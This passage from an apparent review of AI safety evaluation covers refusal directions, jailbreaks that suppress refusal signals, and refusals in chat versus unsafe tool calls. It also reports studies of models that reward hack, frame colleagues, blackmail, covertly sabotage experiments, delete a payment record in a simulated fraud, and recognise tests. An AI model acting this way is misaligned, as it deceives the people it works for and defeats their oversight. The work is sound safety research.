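Zhao and colleagues tested the difference causally by adding a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction didn't change it.

The second result is weaker than it looks. A reader commenting on the online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce words of refusal. If it promotes "No" whatever the question, an unchanged "No" can't show that the model's judgment of the request stayed the same. This objection doesn't apply to the first result, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

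Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the refusal and harmfulness directions separate in certain layers, mainly late ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and that the overall structure recurs in five model families.

These findings suggest that a model can retain information about harm without that information determining its response. The information can also be used to detect harmful prompts. On prompts that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to help, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

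### Scores built from internal signals

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, turned the refusal direction into a score for checking modified versions of a model. They extract the direction from the developer's official chat version. They then measure how closely the hidden states of a modified version point the same way on 11 harmful prompts and 11 jailbreak prompts. The drop from the official version, d, is rescaled using models with known attack success rates, so that a typical unsafe version has a d of roughly 1. The *refusal-alignment score* is

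RAS = 100 / (1 + e^(5(d − 0.75)))

The score is 98 when nothing has changed and 22 when d is 1. Across 18 new versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it correlated at 0.93 with the safety of actual replies. It ranked 83% of model pairs correctly and did not require writing or judging any replies.

The score doesn't always match how safely a model behaves, so it can't replace testing behaviour. One Gemma version was less aligned with the refusal direction than the official model but gave harmful answers to 8% of requests, compared with the official model's 23%. The official version of every model gets 98, however safe it is. The final score also uses no harmless prompts, so a version that treated the Python question like the murder question would not score lower. Huang and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which versions to test more thoroughly.

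Researchers can also track internal measures during training. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that as one such measure rose from 0.06 to 0.24 in Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 24% to 15%. Late in training, the measure fell to 0.20 and attack success rose to 18%. This joint reversal makes it less likely that both merely drifted with time, but the evidence is still correlational.

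Internal differences between training methods don't always match differences in behaviour, so an unusual change to refusal inside a model doesn't show how safe the model will be. In all three of Nguyen and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced similar refusal directions, while training with reasoning produced a more distinct one. On WildJailbreak, however, supervised fine-tuning and training with reasoning had similar attack success rates, and ORPO's was different.

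Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that none of the three methods produces refusals that are spread across many parts of the model, separate from general ability and easy to correct with small edits. For example, steering the supervised version of Llama towards refusal cut its accuracy on knowledge questions from 36% to 17%, and stronger steering cut it to zero. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable under steering.

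All these measurements depend on a direction representing one concept, so the harmful and harmless prompts must differ in little besides harmfulness. Measurements taken before the reply begins also depend on the signal predicting what happens later in the reply. Researchers also have to choose the layers, which Huang and colleagues did partly by hand. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against generalising such findings beyond the tested models. It adds that locating some refusal behaviour in particular components doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

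### From words to actions

An *agent* is a model that can use tools, for example to send payments or edit records. A model that learned from safety training to avoid causing harm should also avoid harmful tool calls, but one that learned only to write refusals may still make them.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left a required approval blank. Their main measure, *conditioned divergence*, is

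unsafe tool calls among requests refused in chat / all requests refused in chat

The table compares it with the rate of unsafe calls among requests the model didn't refuse in chat, a rate that can be calculated from their overall figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among refused requests | Unsafe calls among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
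| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call when it refused in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen3. Command R used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rates don't show good judgment about actions.

The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so their wording may account for some of the gap. Compared with a neutral prompt, a safety reminder in the system prompt cut the divergence from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

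Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal direction was less active in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity was associated with unsafe calls. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The weaker activity explains only part of the gap.

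A model can refuse in its text while making the forbidden tool call, a conflict that *Mind the GAP* (2026) studies. Training on written refusals sometimes carries over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 refusals and 80 harmless answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also withheld harmful calls and still made harmless ones, but the same recipe didn't work cleanly on every model. The researchers ran each combination only once.

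### Safety training that covers only chat

Longer tasks are a harder test because the harm may appear only as the agent works. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. After preference training on chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

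*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated part of this work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to exploit the rewards, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of questions in one set and 5.5% in another, yet misbehaved in 65% of trials where it could frame a colleague. In a second run of the same training, the rate on that test was 39%.

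The experiments didn't include a stage of safety training on chat prompts, so the results don't confirm or contradict Anthropic's finding about such training. They do show that a model can answer questions well and still behave very badly in a particular situation.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that almost all the preference data used to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless came from chats without tools. They concluded that the misconduct arose mostly because the safety data didn't cover agentic situations, rather than because some part of training had rewarded it. One reason they give is that misconduct kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that training were the cause.

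Varying the system prompts in the training data and adding descriptions of tools that weren't useful for the task substantially reduced agentic misconduct, even though the users' requests stayed the same. The earlier data had probably let the model associate good behaviour with the format of an ordinary chat.

As described earlier, training on test-like scenarios reduced misconduct, but the drop didn't extend to separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is surface compliance in a commercial model, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed.

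The effects of training on chat data can carry over to agents under some conditions. In the model spec midtraining experiments described earlier, Anthropic fine-tuned the models on single-exchange conversations, yet the models also misbehaved less as email agents on long tasks with tools.

Newer models still fail in long tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 helped a founder close a company. The model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the figure, so we can't conclude from the first run that it was unable to recognise the fraud.

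Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, so the rates they report don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. If such a search found no failures, that would also be limited evidence of safety, because the testers might have missed a situation that causes one.

### When a model suspects a test

Every behavioural test assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which casts doubt on that assumption for this model.

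Frequent signs of suspicion don't show that suspicion made the model behave better, but they leave few trials for comparison. Only about four in 100 would contain no sign of suspicion. Even if the model misbehaved in 20% of such trials, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four showed no misbehavior.

Comparing runs with and without signs that the model suspects a test works better when both kinds are common. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion mattered. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so monitoring real use remains necessary.

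### What each test can rule out

The middle column gives the explanation for good behaviour that a good result on each test makes unlikely.

| Test | Explanation it counts against | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests in unfamiliar forms | The model reacts only to familiar wording, or refuses anything unusual | An untried attack would work |
| Continuing from a harmful opening, with per-token KL | Safety depends only on the first few words | The model has learned one more narrow pattern |
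| Further training on harmless tasks | Small changes to the model remove its safety | Other tasks, or harmful examples, would remove it |
| Steering along a harmfulness direction | The model has no usable signal for harm apart from refusal | The signal doesn't control behaviour in new situations |
| Refusal-alignment score | A modified version has lost most of the original's refusal signal | The original was unsafe, or the new version over-refuses |
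| The same requests in chat and with tools | The model refuses only in words | It fails in longer tasks |
| Long agentic tasks unlike the training data | Good behaviour is limited to chat or familiar scenarios | It behaves well because it suspects a test |
| Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion | Good behaviour depends on voiced suspicion | It recognises tests without saying so |
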